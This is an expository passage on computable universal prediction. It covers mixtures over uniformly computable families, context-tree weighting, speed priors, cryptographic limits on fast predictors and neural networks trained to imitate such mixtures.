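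## Classes whose mixture can be computed

A computable predictor cannot cover all the computable measures, as the diagonal argument shows, but it can cover many smaller classes. Most of the useful ones are uniformly computable families, in which one program computes every member from its index in a list. Another program can then compute the mixture, given suitable weights.

### Cutting off the sum

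Let $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ be a uniformly computable family, and let $w_1,w_2,\dots$ be computable positive rational weights that sum to one. The mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it to within any $\varepsilon>0$. The program adds up the weights until they pass $1-\varepsilon/2$ and ignores the remaining members, which contribute at most $\varepsilon/2$ because no probability exceeds 1. It then computes $\nu_i(x)$ to within $\varepsilon/2$ for each member it kept. The weights of these members sum to at most one, so the errors add at most another $\varepsilon/2$.

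For example, we can list the coins with fractional bias as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and give them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first four coins contribute 1/8 + 1/36 + 1/18 + 1/256, or about 0.212, to the probability of the string 11. The others have a total weight of 1/16, so the true probability lies between 0.212 and 0.275.

The program needs the sum of the weights to determine when to stop. Let $c$ again be the uncomputable sum of $2^{-n}$ over every $n$ whose program halts. If we run all programs side by side and give the $i$-th member the weight $w_i = 2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of the $i$-th program to halt, then a program can compute each weight but not their sum, which is $c$. If the first member always produces ones and all the others start with a 0, the mixture predicts a 1 as the first symbol with probability $w_1/c$. No program can compute this probability,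 because dividing $w_1$ by it would give $c$.

A forecast is a ratio, $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, so $\xi(x)$ must be positive, and the program must compute it more accurately as $x$ gets longer. Putting a fair coin first on the list, with weight 1/2, keeps $\xi(x)$ positive and gives every string of 20 symbols probability at least $2^{-21}$. To get the forecast to within 0.01, we can then ignore members with a total weight of about $0.01\cdot2^{-21}$. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this leaves 28 members to compute. With weights $1/(i(i+1))$, it leaves about 210 million. The halving weights therefore need much less computation, but they give weaker bounds for members far down the list, since the loss bound for the $i$-th member is $i$ bits instead of about $2\log i$.

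### There is no largest such class

The mixture over a uniformly computable family is computable, so its bad sequence is also computable. The mixture dominates every member of the family but not this sequence, so the sequence can't be in the family. If we put the sequence at the head of the family's list, we get a larger uniformly computable family.

There is no best computable predictor either. If we patch a computable predictor $\rho$ with its bad sequence, as we did with Laplace's rule, the new predictor loses at most one bit more than $\rho$ on any other data. Once the data depart from the bad sequence, the new predictor makes exactly the same forecasts as $\rho$. It therefore covers strictly more than $\rho$, whether the criterion is total variation, convergence of the next forecast or a vanishing average loss.

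*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows how to add a whole uniformly computable family to a predictor in one step. The old predictor keeps half the weight and the new members share the rest, each with half the weight of the one before. To compute the mixture with an error below $2^{-n}$, a program needs only the first $n+1$ new members, each to within $2^{-2n}$. The mixture still converges in total variation wherever the old predictor did. If only the old predictor's next forecast converged, mixing can destroy that convergence. Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that averaging a good predictor with an arbitrary measure keeps the forecasts accurate at almost all steps, but Ryabko and Hutter found a case where they go wrong at infinitely many steps.

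Belot also constructs, for every computable predictor, a computable "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first one fails. After each history, the twin gives probability 0.9 to the symbol that the first predictor considers less likely. The two forecasts differ by at least about 0.4, so the true probability is always at least about 0.2 away from one of them. Averaging the two predictors avoids having to choose between them, because the average covers everything that either of them covers in total variation. The obstacle is that the average also has a bad sequence.

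A computable predictor succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many, with some of each among the sequences that begin with any given string, so counting can't show how common failure is. Belot compares success and failure with a game, described here for a program that names the next symbol instead of giving a probability. Two players take turns adding a block of symbols, of any length, to a growing string. The first player wants the program to be right about the resulting infinite sequence at almost all steps, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by doubling the length of the string on each turn, using only symbols that the program gets wrong, because at least half of all the guesses so far are then wrong. A computer can play this strategy. In this sense failure is far more common than success, and Belot proves a similar result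 for measures. The comparison depends on a choice of topology, and it doesn't give the probability that a real process will defeat a given predictor.

### A complete answer for sequences

A list of the members is enough to build a computable predictor. For deterministic sequences it is also necessary, by a theorem that Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1972. In their setting a program sees the symbols so far and names the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. One program can learn every sequence in a set if and only if the set lies inside a uniformly computable family of sequences. (An equivalent condition, which Belot also reports, is that one computable bound limits the cost of computing all of them.)

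Two of Belot's propositions together give a short proof. Suppose first that a program learns every sequence in the set. Extending each finite string forever, by repeatedly appending the symbol the program predicts next, gives a uniformly computable family of sequences. If the program makes no mistakes on some sequence after step $N$, then extending the first $N$ symbols in this way reproduces the whole sequence. So the family contains every sequence the program learns.

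Conversely, suppose we have the list. After $n$ symbols, we check the first $n$ sequences on the list and predict the next symbol of the earliest one that agrees with the data, or predict 0 if none does. If the true sequence is the $k$-th on the list, then once $n \ge k$, at least one of the sequences we check always agrees with the data. Each mistake from then on rules out one of the $k-1$ sequences before the true one, so we make only finitely many mistakes.

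The mixture over the same list does much better than this method, which can make hundreds of mistakes if the true sequence is the 1,000th on the list. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the mixture's total loss on that sequence is at most $\log(1000\cdot1001)$, or 19.9 bits. Each step at which the mixture gives the correct symbol probability 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so there can be at most 19 such steps.

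The theorem covers, for example, all sequences that a program can compute using only loops whose length it determines before they start, because we can list all such programs. It rules out some sets that look just as easy, such as the set of computable sequences in which the frequency of zeros tends to zero. A program that learned all of these would have to learn every sequence that ends in an endless run of ones, so it would eventually predict 1 if we kept writing ones. We could then build a sequence in which the $j$-th run of ones is longer than $2^j$ and continues until the program predicts 1, at which point we write a 0 and start the next run. This sequence is computable and its frequency of zeros tends to zero, but the program mispredicts every zero.

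Laplace's rule nevertheless has a vanishing average loss on all these sequences. On a string of $n$ symbols with $k$ zeros, it loses

$$\log(n+1)+\log\binom nk$$

bits, which is about 88 bits for ten zeros among 1,000 symbols. A set of sequences can therefore have a computable predictor by this lenient standard without fitting into any uniformly computable family.

### The same question for measures

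Some classes of computable measures don't fit into any uniformly computable family even though a computable predictor covers them, and this remains true if we require the predictor to dominate every measure in the class. Let $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ be any uniformly computable family. Define a process that tosses a fair coin until the first 1 appears. If this happens on toss $k$, the next symbol is a 1 with probability $a_k$, which is either 1/4 or 3/4, and all later symbols are fair tosses again. The string of $k-1$ zeros followed by 11 then has probability $2^{-k}a_k$. A program can estimate the probability that $\nu_k$ gives to this string and choose $a_k$ so that the process gives the string a different probability. The resulting measure is computable and differs from every $\nu_k$. For any choice of the $a_k$, a fair coin gives every string at least 2/3 of the probability that the process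 gives it. The computable measures that a fair coin dominates therefore don't fit into any uniformly computable family.

The proof of Ryabko's separability theorem still works if we require each step to be computable. It then shows that a class has a computable predictor in total variation if and only if some uniformly computable family contains measures arbitrarily close, in total variation, to every member of the class.

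If such a family exists, its mixture is computable, and by the earlier argument every member of the class is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. Conversely, suppose a computable $\rho$ covers the class. Multiplying $\rho$ by each step function from the earlier proof, now with positive heights, and rescaling the products gives measures that a single program can compute from a list of the step functions. Some of these measures come arbitrarily close to any measure with a density with respect to $\rho$.

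This argument needs densities, so it doesn't extend to the weaker standards, and coins show how much can change under them. No computable predictor dominates all coins with computable biases. Given a computable predictor $\rho$, we construct a bias that prevents dominance by choosing its decimal digits in stages. At stage $k$ we choose the next $k$ digits, followed by a 5 to keep the bias away from the ends of the interval that those digits define. There are $10^k$ such intervals. If the bias is well inside one of them, then after enough tosses the frequency of ones falls in the same interval with probability above 0.99. The frequency can be in only one interval at a time, so for some interval $\rho$ assigns this event a probability of at most $10^{-k}$. We choose the digits of that interval, or of one nearly as improbable. The ratio between the coin's probability and that of $\rho$ therefore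 grows without limit as $k$ increases.

Laplace's rule still learns to forecast the next toss of every one of these coins. The table collects the cases so far.

| Class | Does it fit into a uniformly computable family? | Does a computable predictor dominate it? | Does a computable predictor have vanishing average loss on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with fractional bias | yes | yes | yes |
| Computable measures that a fair coin dominates | no | yes | yes |
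| Coins with computable bias | no | no | yes |
| Computable sequences with ever rarer zeros | no | no | yes |
| All computable sequences | no | no | no |

Belot does not prove a counterpart of the Bārzdiņš-Freivalds theorem for forecasts of the next symbol. For average log loss, Ryabko knew of no useful necessary and sufficient condition even when the predictor may be uncomputable, so a condition for computable predictors probably won't be found soon.

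### Naming the measure instead of predicting

Related work studies how a program can identify the measure that generated the data. As the program reads more symbols, it makes a series of guesses, each of which is a program that computes a measure. The guesses should eventually settle on a correct one.

Requiring the true measure would be too strict. In an example from *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014), a machine tosses a coin and then either prints zeros forever or imitates a second machine. Any output of the second machine is also a plausible output of the first. The paper therefore requires only that the data be *random* for the named measure $\mu$, meaning that no computable statistical test rejects it. Equivalently, for some constant $d$, every program that prints a beginning $x$ of the data is longer than $-\log\mu(x)-d$ bits.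 The smallest such $d$, the *deficiency*, measures how badly $\mu$ fits the data.

Uniformly computable families pass this test too. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2013) uses a list in which every measure appears infinitely often. After each new symbol, the program outputs the first position $i$ on the list at which the deficiency found so far is below $i$. The estimates only rise, as the program finds shorter descriptions of the data, so a position that fails this condition once will always fail it. The true measure has a finite deficiency and appears at arbitrarily late positions, so at least one position never fails. The output eventually settles on the first position that never fails.

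An early version of that preprint made the stronger claim that one program could identify every coin with a computable bias. Bienvenu and colleagues proved this false, and Vitányi and Chater corrected the claim. For any $\delta>0$, no program succeeds with probability at least $\delta$ on every such coin, even if it may keep changing its guess as long as the deficiency stays bounded. This problem does not arise for coins with fractional bias, because we can list them.

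The proof assumes that some program succeeds this often. There is then a small range of biases in which the program's probability of being visibly wrong after some step $N$ never exceeds a number $q$. The range contains a computable bias for which this probability stays just below $q$ no matter how late we start looking for errors. At this bias the program succeeds with probability $\delta$, so for some large $K$ it has output a measure on most of the successful histories of length $K$. Because there are only finitely many such measures, we can pick another computable bias that is incompatible with all of them and so close to the old one that the first $K$ symbols have almost the same probabilities. With the new bias, all those guesses turn out to be wrong, which raises the probability of visible error to nearly $q+\delta$ and contradicts the choice of $q$.

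Barmpalias, Fang and Stephan (2018), in *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications*, show that a program can identify the coins in a class from their tosses if and only if a program can identify the biases from their binary digits. The difficulty is therefore in finding a program for a number, even with access to as many of its digits as needed, rather than in the noise of the tosses, which reveal the bias only gradually. With an oracle, a program can identify all computable coins exactly when the oracle allows it to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function.

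The equivalence also extends a result of Lenore and Manuel Blum from sequences to coins. There are two classes of coins such that one program can identify every coin in the first and another can identify every coin in the second, but no single program can identify all the coins in the two classes combined. Two computable predictors, however, can always be combined into one, since their average dominates everything that either dominates.

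Identifying a sequence can be easier than predicting it, as well as harder. Suppose we number all programs and call a sequence *self-describing* if it starts with $k$ ones and a 0, where $k$ is the number of a program that prints the whole sequence. To identify such a sequence, we only have to read off $k$. Belot shows that no computable predictor learns all of these sequences, even if it may err at a vanishing fraction of steps. Running program $k$ gives the next symbol of a self-describing sequence, but other histories start with the number of a program that never prints anything, and a computable predictor has to give a forecast there too. If we allow a predictor to run forever on histories that don't occur, it can learn all the self-describing sequences, but no such predictor learns every computable measure.

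Bienvenu and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the guesses may keep changing and the deficiency may grow without limit, a single program succeeds on all data that are random for some computable measure. A simpler theorem of Leo Harrington's, which inspired the proof, shows why this doesn't contradict the diagonal argument. Given a beginning $x$ of a computable sequence, Harrington's method outputs a program that finds symbol $m$ by spending time $m$ looking for the smallest program that prints something beginning with $x$, then running that smallest program. Once $x$ is long enough to rule out the smaller wrong programs, the search finds a correct one for all large $m$. The output program is therefore right about all but finitely many symbols, but the next symbol may be among the exceptions, so a forecaster can't rely on it.

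### Processes with finite memory

For some classes a program can compute the mixture exactly, without cutting off a sum. Laplace's mixture of all coins is one example. The *Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator*, from 1981, is another mixture of all coins that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. After a history with $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives a 1 the probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

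On every string of $n$ symbols, the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture loses at most $\tfrac12\log n+1$ bits more than the best coin for that string. On 1,000 ones in a row it loses 5.8 bits, compared with about 10 for Laplace's rule.

To cover processes with memory $k$, we count which symbols have followed each of the $2^k$ blocks of $k$ symbols, and apply the estimator to the counts for the current block. The first $k$ symbols have no complete block before them, so we give each of them probability 1/2. We call this predictor $\lambda_k$. It is a mixture over uncountably many processes, but a program can compute each of its probabilities exactly as a fraction.

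The predictors $\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\dots$ form a uniformly computable family, so we can mix them over all memory lengths. With weights $1/((k+1)(k+2))$, the infinite sum becomes finite. On a string of length $n$, every $\lambda_k$ with $k\ge n$ gives probability $2^{-n}$, and these predictors have a total weight of $1/(n+1)$. Therefore

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_k(x)}{(k+1)(k+2)}+\frac{2^{-n}}{n+1}.$$

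Boris Ryabko describes his mixture for stationary processes as having this form, with Laplace's rule in place of the estimator. A computable predictor can therefore have an average loss that approaches zero on every stationary process, including those with uncomputable probabilities.

Such a mixture learns long patterns slowly. A memory of ten symbols needs 1,024 pairs of counts, and after 1,000 symbols most of them contain almost no data. Predicting real sequences often requires a long memory only in certain situations. In English text, for instance, the letter after a q is easy to guess without looking further back.

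### Context-tree weighting

A *context tree* specifies how many recent symbols to use when predicting the next one. It starts with one group containing all histories and may split that group by the most recent symbol, split the resulting groups by the symbol before that, and so on. Each final group, or leaf, has its own probability for the next symbol. In a tree with three leaves, for example, this probability might depend on only the last symbol if that symbol is a 1, and on the last two symbols otherwise.

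A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a split with a tree of depth at most $D-1$ on each side. If there are $N$ trees of depth at most $D-1$, there are $N^2+1$ of depth at most $D$. This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for maximum depths 1 to 5. In 1995, Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published *context-tree weighting*, a way to mix over all of these trees without considering them one by one.

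For each context $s$, a block of the most recent symbols, let $E_s$ be the probability that the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives to the symbols that have followed $s$. At the maximum depth, set $P_s=E_s$. For shorter contexts, set

$$P_s=\tfrac12E_s+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the contexts that look one symbol further back. The first term stands for making $s$ a leaf, and the second for splitting it. Multiplying out the products gives one term for every tree, so the value for the empty context is the mixture over all of them. At depth 2, the tree with a single leaf has weight 1/2 and each of the other four trees has weight 1/8.

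Suppose the symbols 01 are already known and the next four are 0101. Both zeros followed a 1, and both ones followed a 0. The table shows the values after these four symbols, and the new value of $P_s$ if another 0 follows.

| Recent symbols $s$ | Zeros and ones that followed | $E_s$ | $P_s$ | $P_s$ after another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 2 and 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 11 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
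| 10 | 0 and 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 00 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| empty | 2 and 2 | 3/128 | 21/256 | 33/512 |

For the empty context, the recursion gives ½ · 3/128 + ½ · 3/8 · 3/8 = 21/256. Summing over the five trees directly gives the same number, since the four trees that split at least once all give the data probability 9/64. The forecast for another 0 is 33/512 divided by 21/256, which is 11/14, or about 0.79, while an estimator that ignored the context would give 1/2.

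In the last column, only the values for the contexts 01, 1 and the empty context change. These contexts form a single path through the tree. With a maximum depth of 4, the algorithm updates five contexts per symbol to average over 677 trees, and with a depth of 5 it updates six to average over 458,330.

The mixture also adapts to the size of the tree that suits the data. On a sequence of $n$ symbols, it uses at most $2S-1$ more bits than the best tree with $S$ leaves and the best probabilities because of the tree's weight, plus at most $S\left(\tfrac12\log(n/S)+1\right)$ because the probabilities are unknown. For a two-leaf tree and any sequence of 1,000 symbols, the total is at most about 14 bits.

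## Classes limited by running time

Context-tree weighting is fast, but its class contains only trees of limited depth. A much larger class contains everything that a program can generate quickly. This class is a natural choice for someone who doubts that the process behind the data has had time for a very long computation. The next question is how fast a predictor for this class can be.

### The diagonal argument with a clock

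Suppose a predictor takes at most $T(n)$ steps to forecast the $n$-th symbol. A program can print the first $n$ symbols of the predictor's bad sequence by computing $n$ forecasts, which takes about $T(1)+T(2)+\dots+T(n)$ steps. If $T(n)=n^2$, this sum is about $n^3/3$, or about 334 million steps for the first 1,000 symbols. Such a predictor therefore can't cover every sequence whose first $n$ symbols some program can print in about $n^3/3$ steps.

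A program runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^3$. If the forecasts can be computed in polynomial time, so can the bad sequence. So no polynomial-time predictor covers every polynomial-time sequence.

A somewhat slower predictor can succeed on the class of all sequences whose first $n$ symbols some program prints within $t(n)$ steps, where $t$ is easy to compute. We can list these sequences by running every program and filling in zeros once it misses its deadline. The resulting family is uniformly computable because the deadline means we don't have to tell a slow program from one that has stopped. If the mixture starts with a fair coin and each later member has half the weight of the one before it, a forecast needs only slightly more than $n$ members. It therefore takes roughly $n\cdot t(n)$ steps, apart from the overhead of simulating the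 programs. For $t(n)=n^3$ this is about $n^4$ steps per forecast, whereas the diagonal argument shows only that a predictor needs more than about $n^2$ on average.

Vladimir Vovk proved a similar result for measures in 1989. In his class, a program computes the probability of a string of length $n$ in polynomial time after reading only about $\log n$ bits of the measure's description. The description may be infinitely long, but only polynomially many of its possible beginnings matter at each length, so a polynomial-time predictor can cover the whole class. The user must fix the polynomial in advance, and the predictor may fail on measures that need a higher power of $n$.

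### Speed priors

To avoid choosing a polynomial, we can keep every program in the mixture and give slow ones less weight. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the Solomonoff-Levin mixture $M$ assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, the *speed prior*, uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of length $\ell(p)\le i$ runs for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. The prior is

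$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. A program that needs more time first succeeds in a later phase, which has less weight.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this formula is equivalent to a simpler one, and they propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$, then

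$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_p\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_p\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Suppose a 10-bit program prints $x$ in a million steps and a 20-bit program prints it in a thousand. $M$ does not account for running time, so it gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Under $S_{Kt}$ the two have almost equal weight. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the shorter program has about 1,049 times the weight, because this formula penalizes length twice.

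$S_{Kt}$ covers all measures that a program can compute in polynomial time, even if the program gets the probabilities right only up to a constant factor. The proof turns such a measure $\mu$ into a decoder, a program that reads coin flips and prints data distributed according to $\mu$. Some run of about $\log(1/\mu(x))$ flips makes the decoder print $x$, and it does so in polynomial time. This single run contributes enough to the sum to give

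$$S_{Kt}(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\mu(x)}{g(n)}$$

for some polynomial $g$. This is weaker than dominance, since the guaranteed fraction shrinks as $n$ grows, but the log loss is still only $O(\log n)$. If $g(n)=n^3$, it is at most 30 bits after 1,000 symbols and 60 after a million.

The usual bound for decisions with losses between 0 and 1 also holds, with a term of order $\log n$ replacing $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Filan and colleagues conclude that the predictor's total expected loss exceeds an informed forecaster's by at most order $\sqrt{n\log n}$. On a polynomial-time sequence, where the informed forecaster makes no mistakes, the predictor makes at most order $\log n$ mistakes.

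The same proof gives a much weaker bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, because the doubled penalty replaces $\mu(x)$ by $\mu(x)^2$. This makes no difference for a deterministic sequence, where $\mu(x)=1$, so $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also makes only logarithmically many mistakes on polynomial-time sequences. But it predicts random data poorly. A sum of squares is at most the square of the sum, so $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is at most a constant times $M(x)^2$. On fair coin flips, the expected value of $\log(1/M(x))$ is at least $n$, so the expected value of $\log(1/S_{\text{Fast}}(x))$ is at least $2n$ minus a constant. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ therefore loses about one bit per symbol relative to the true distribution.

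This doesn't show that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ makes bad decisions. On coin flips, it gives the symbols that occur an average probability of only about 1/4, but it is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the two possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. Their ratio may still be nearly right, and decisions depend only on that ratio. Filan and colleagues suspected that their bound on decisions fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on random sources, but left the question open, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

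A program can compute both $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and $S_{Kt}$ to any relative accuracy, but slowly. The first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps in total. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, all later phases together contribute at most $2^{-k}$. Since $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ can be as small as about $2^{-2n}$ for a string $x$ of $n$ symbols, the program needs about $2n$ phases. A string of 20 symbols therefore takes 40 phases and nearly $10^{14}$ steps, ignoring constants. For $S_{Kt}$, the bound on the contribution of later phases shrinks only like $1/k$, because very long programs might still be fast. The same string would then take about a million phases, each more than twice as long as the one before.

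| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on polynomial-time sequences | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Log loss on polynomial-time random sources | can grow in proportion to $n$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Time that suffices for any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time that suffices along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works on all strings. Any such approximation would mispredict every symbol of some polynomial-time sequence, but both priors predict all such sequences well. The polynomial in the last row applies only to data from a polynomial-time sequence, so it does not contradict this result. On other histories, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ may take far longer.

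A simple shortcut is to stop every program after a fixed number of steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a limit of $n^2$ steps to make a speed prior suitable for a quantum algorithm, but the result is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

### One source that defeats every fast predictor

The diagonal argument builds a different bad sequence for each predictor. Cryptography suggests a stronger obstacle, a single source that defeats all fast predictors, but this depends on an unproven but widely believed assumption.

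A function $f$ is *one-way* if it is easy to compute and hard to invert. More precisely, a program computes $f$ in polynomial time, but no randomized polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of inverting it. The algorithm is given $f(r)$ for a random $n$-bit input $r$ and must find some input with the same value. For every such algorithm and every polynomial $q$, the chance of success must be below $1/q(n)$ for all large enough $n$. If we require this only for infinitely many $n$, the function is *infinitely-often one-way*. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.

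Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that one-way functions exist if and only if *pseudorandom generators* do. A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time program that expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose a generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. A mixture that gives equal weight to all $2^{256}$ possible outputs loses at most 256 bits in total. After a few hundred symbols, it has usually identified the seed and predicts the rest with near certainty. But computing this mixture directly requires trying $2^{256}$ seeds.

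A fast predictor can hardly do better than say 1/2 every time. On a million real coin flips, any predictor beats the fair coin's score by 20 bits or more with probability at most $2^{-20}$, since otherwise its probabilities would add up to more than one. If a fast predictor did this noticeably more often on the generator's output, we could use it to distinguish that output from coin flips. So while the slow mixture loses 256 bits, a fast predictor loses close to a million. (The definition concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so strictly speaking it says nothing about 256 bits in particular.)

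Vovk's polynomial-time predictor avoids this problem because its measures use only about $\log n$ bits of description by step $n$. A generator with a seed that short would have only polynomially many seeds, so a fast predictor could try them all. The time needed to predict a class therefore depends on how many bits of description its measures use, as well as on how fast they run.

*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) shows that the barrier also applies to quantum algorithms that predict quantum sources, assuming a quantum counterpart of infinitely-often one-way functions exists.

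### Extrapolation if one-way functions do not exist

The converse also holds: without one-way functions, fast universal prediction is possible on average. Impagliazzo and Levin, in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990), suggested this and named the method *universal extrapolation*, but they neither defined it formally nor published a proof. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied both. (Pessiland is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which the problems in NP are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist.)

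Their theorem covers sources with a hidden state. An efficient program first draws a secret initial state of $s$ bits. At each step, another efficient program uses the current state and fresh random bits to print a symbol, which may itself be a string, and to update the state. The theorem states that no infinitely-often one-way function exists if and only if there is

- a single randomized polynomial-time algorithm such that,
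- for every such source and every $\varepsilon,\delta>0$,
- if we pick a step at random from the first $m=O(s/(\varepsilon^2\delta))$,
- then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm's forecast of the next symbol is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution, given the past symbols and the secret initial state.

The probability includes the random choice of the step and of the secret state. "Within $\varepsilon$" refers to total variation for the next symbol only. The algorithm doesn't know which source it faces and never sees the initial state, but it must forecast about as well as someone who knows that state.

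The proof treats the data so far as the output of a function whose input is the source's random bits. If no function is one-way, a fast algorithm can invert this one and, by a theorem of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, even sample almost uniformly from all the inputs that fit the data. Rerunning the source on a sampled input and continuing for one more symbol gives a sample from the correct forecast.

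Hirahara and Nanashima use a universal machine, so their method does not require knowledge of the source. Let $Q^t(x)$ be the probability that the machine prints $x$ within $t$ steps when given $t$ coin flips as input. If an efficient program with a $d$-bit description generates the data, the coin flips begin with that description with probability at least $2^{-O(d)}$. For large enough $t$, $Q^t$ therefore gives every string at least that fraction of its true probability, so its total log loss is $O(d)$. The average loss over $m$ prediction steps is $O(d/m)$, so when $m$ is large the loss is small at most steps. With $s=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, about a million steps suffice, up to a constant factor. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum's earlier algorithm, from 2006, required knowledge of the source, and its bound for the same case is about a billion steps.

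*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states Impagliazzo and Levin's equivalence with weaker quantifiers. Ordinary one-way functions do not exist if and only if, for every sampling program and every polynomial $p$, some algorithm recovers suitable random bits from the program's output with error at most $1/p(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. This algorithm may depend on the sampling program, whereas Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm works for all sources.

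The theorem holds only on average, and some secret states remain hard. The running time grows exponentially with the state's *computational depth*, which is $-\log Q^t(x)$ minus the length of the shortest program for $x$. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Efficient programs rarely produce such strings, and the probability of a depth above $k$ is at most about $t\cdot2^{-k}$. But there are exponentially many deep strings, and the algorithm may be no better than brute force on them.

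### Removing the average

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) constructs an algorithm for all efficient sources, including those with deep states. The construction needs the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can approximate the *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within $t$ steps. The estimate must be at least the length of the shortest program with no time limit, and at most a logarithmic term above the time-bounded length.

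Under this assumption, a single algorithm predicts every source that an $s$-bit program generates within $t$ steps. If each symbol is a string of $n$ bits, the algorithm needs $s\,n^2\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in $t$. Another version needs $O(s/(\varepsilon^2\delta))$ rounds, but its running time is $t^{O(1/\delta)}$. Any algorithm needs at least about $s/\varepsilon^2+s/\delta$ rounds, regardless of its running time.

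The assumption implies that one-way functions do not exist, so most cryptographers presumably think it is false. Even average-case versions of it seem out of reach. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if computing time-bounded complexity is mildly hard on average.

Another theorem in the 2025 paper needs no assumption and gives an explicit family of polynomial-time predictors. If some polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to any fixed accuracy, then for each accuracy some predictor in the family can too. Each predictor cuts the history into short blocks of fixed length and runs random programs that can read all the earlier blocks. It keeps the outputs that agree with the current block so far and uses the next bit of such an output as a sample from its forecast. Because the block length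 is fixed, a reasonable share of the outputs pass this check.

The family has one parameter for accuracy and another for the time limit. By the diagonal argument, no single time limit is enough. For each member of the family, some slower program generates a source that this member fails to predict but another member can predict. The theorem therefore gives no best polynomial-time predictor. According to the paper, the method may also be too slow in practice, because simulating a universal machine introduces large constants.

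### Training a neural network on random programs

We can try to train a neural network to imitate a mixture instead of computing the mixture directly. We draw a random program, run it, show the network the output one symbol at a time, and adjust the network to reduce its log loss. The forecaster with the lowest expected loss uses the distribution of the training sequences, which is the mixture over the programs. When we choose the training data, we therefore also choose the mixture's class and weights.

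Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a language of seven instructions and an alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program could use at most 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The networks included Transformers (the design behind most large language models) and LSTMs (an older design that updates an internal memory after each symbol).

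The clearest test used binary data from random context trees of depth up to 24, where context-tree weighting gives the exact mixture to compare against. After training on such data, the largest Transformer matched the exact mixture on sequences of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM came close. A network can therefore learn to imitate a mixture over a very large class. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

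Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact mixture to compare with the networks on random programs, so they used an upper bound on its loss, computed from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat this bound, and larger networks did better. Since the bound is loose, we can't tell from this how close the networks came to the mixture. The Transformers trained on random programs also showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

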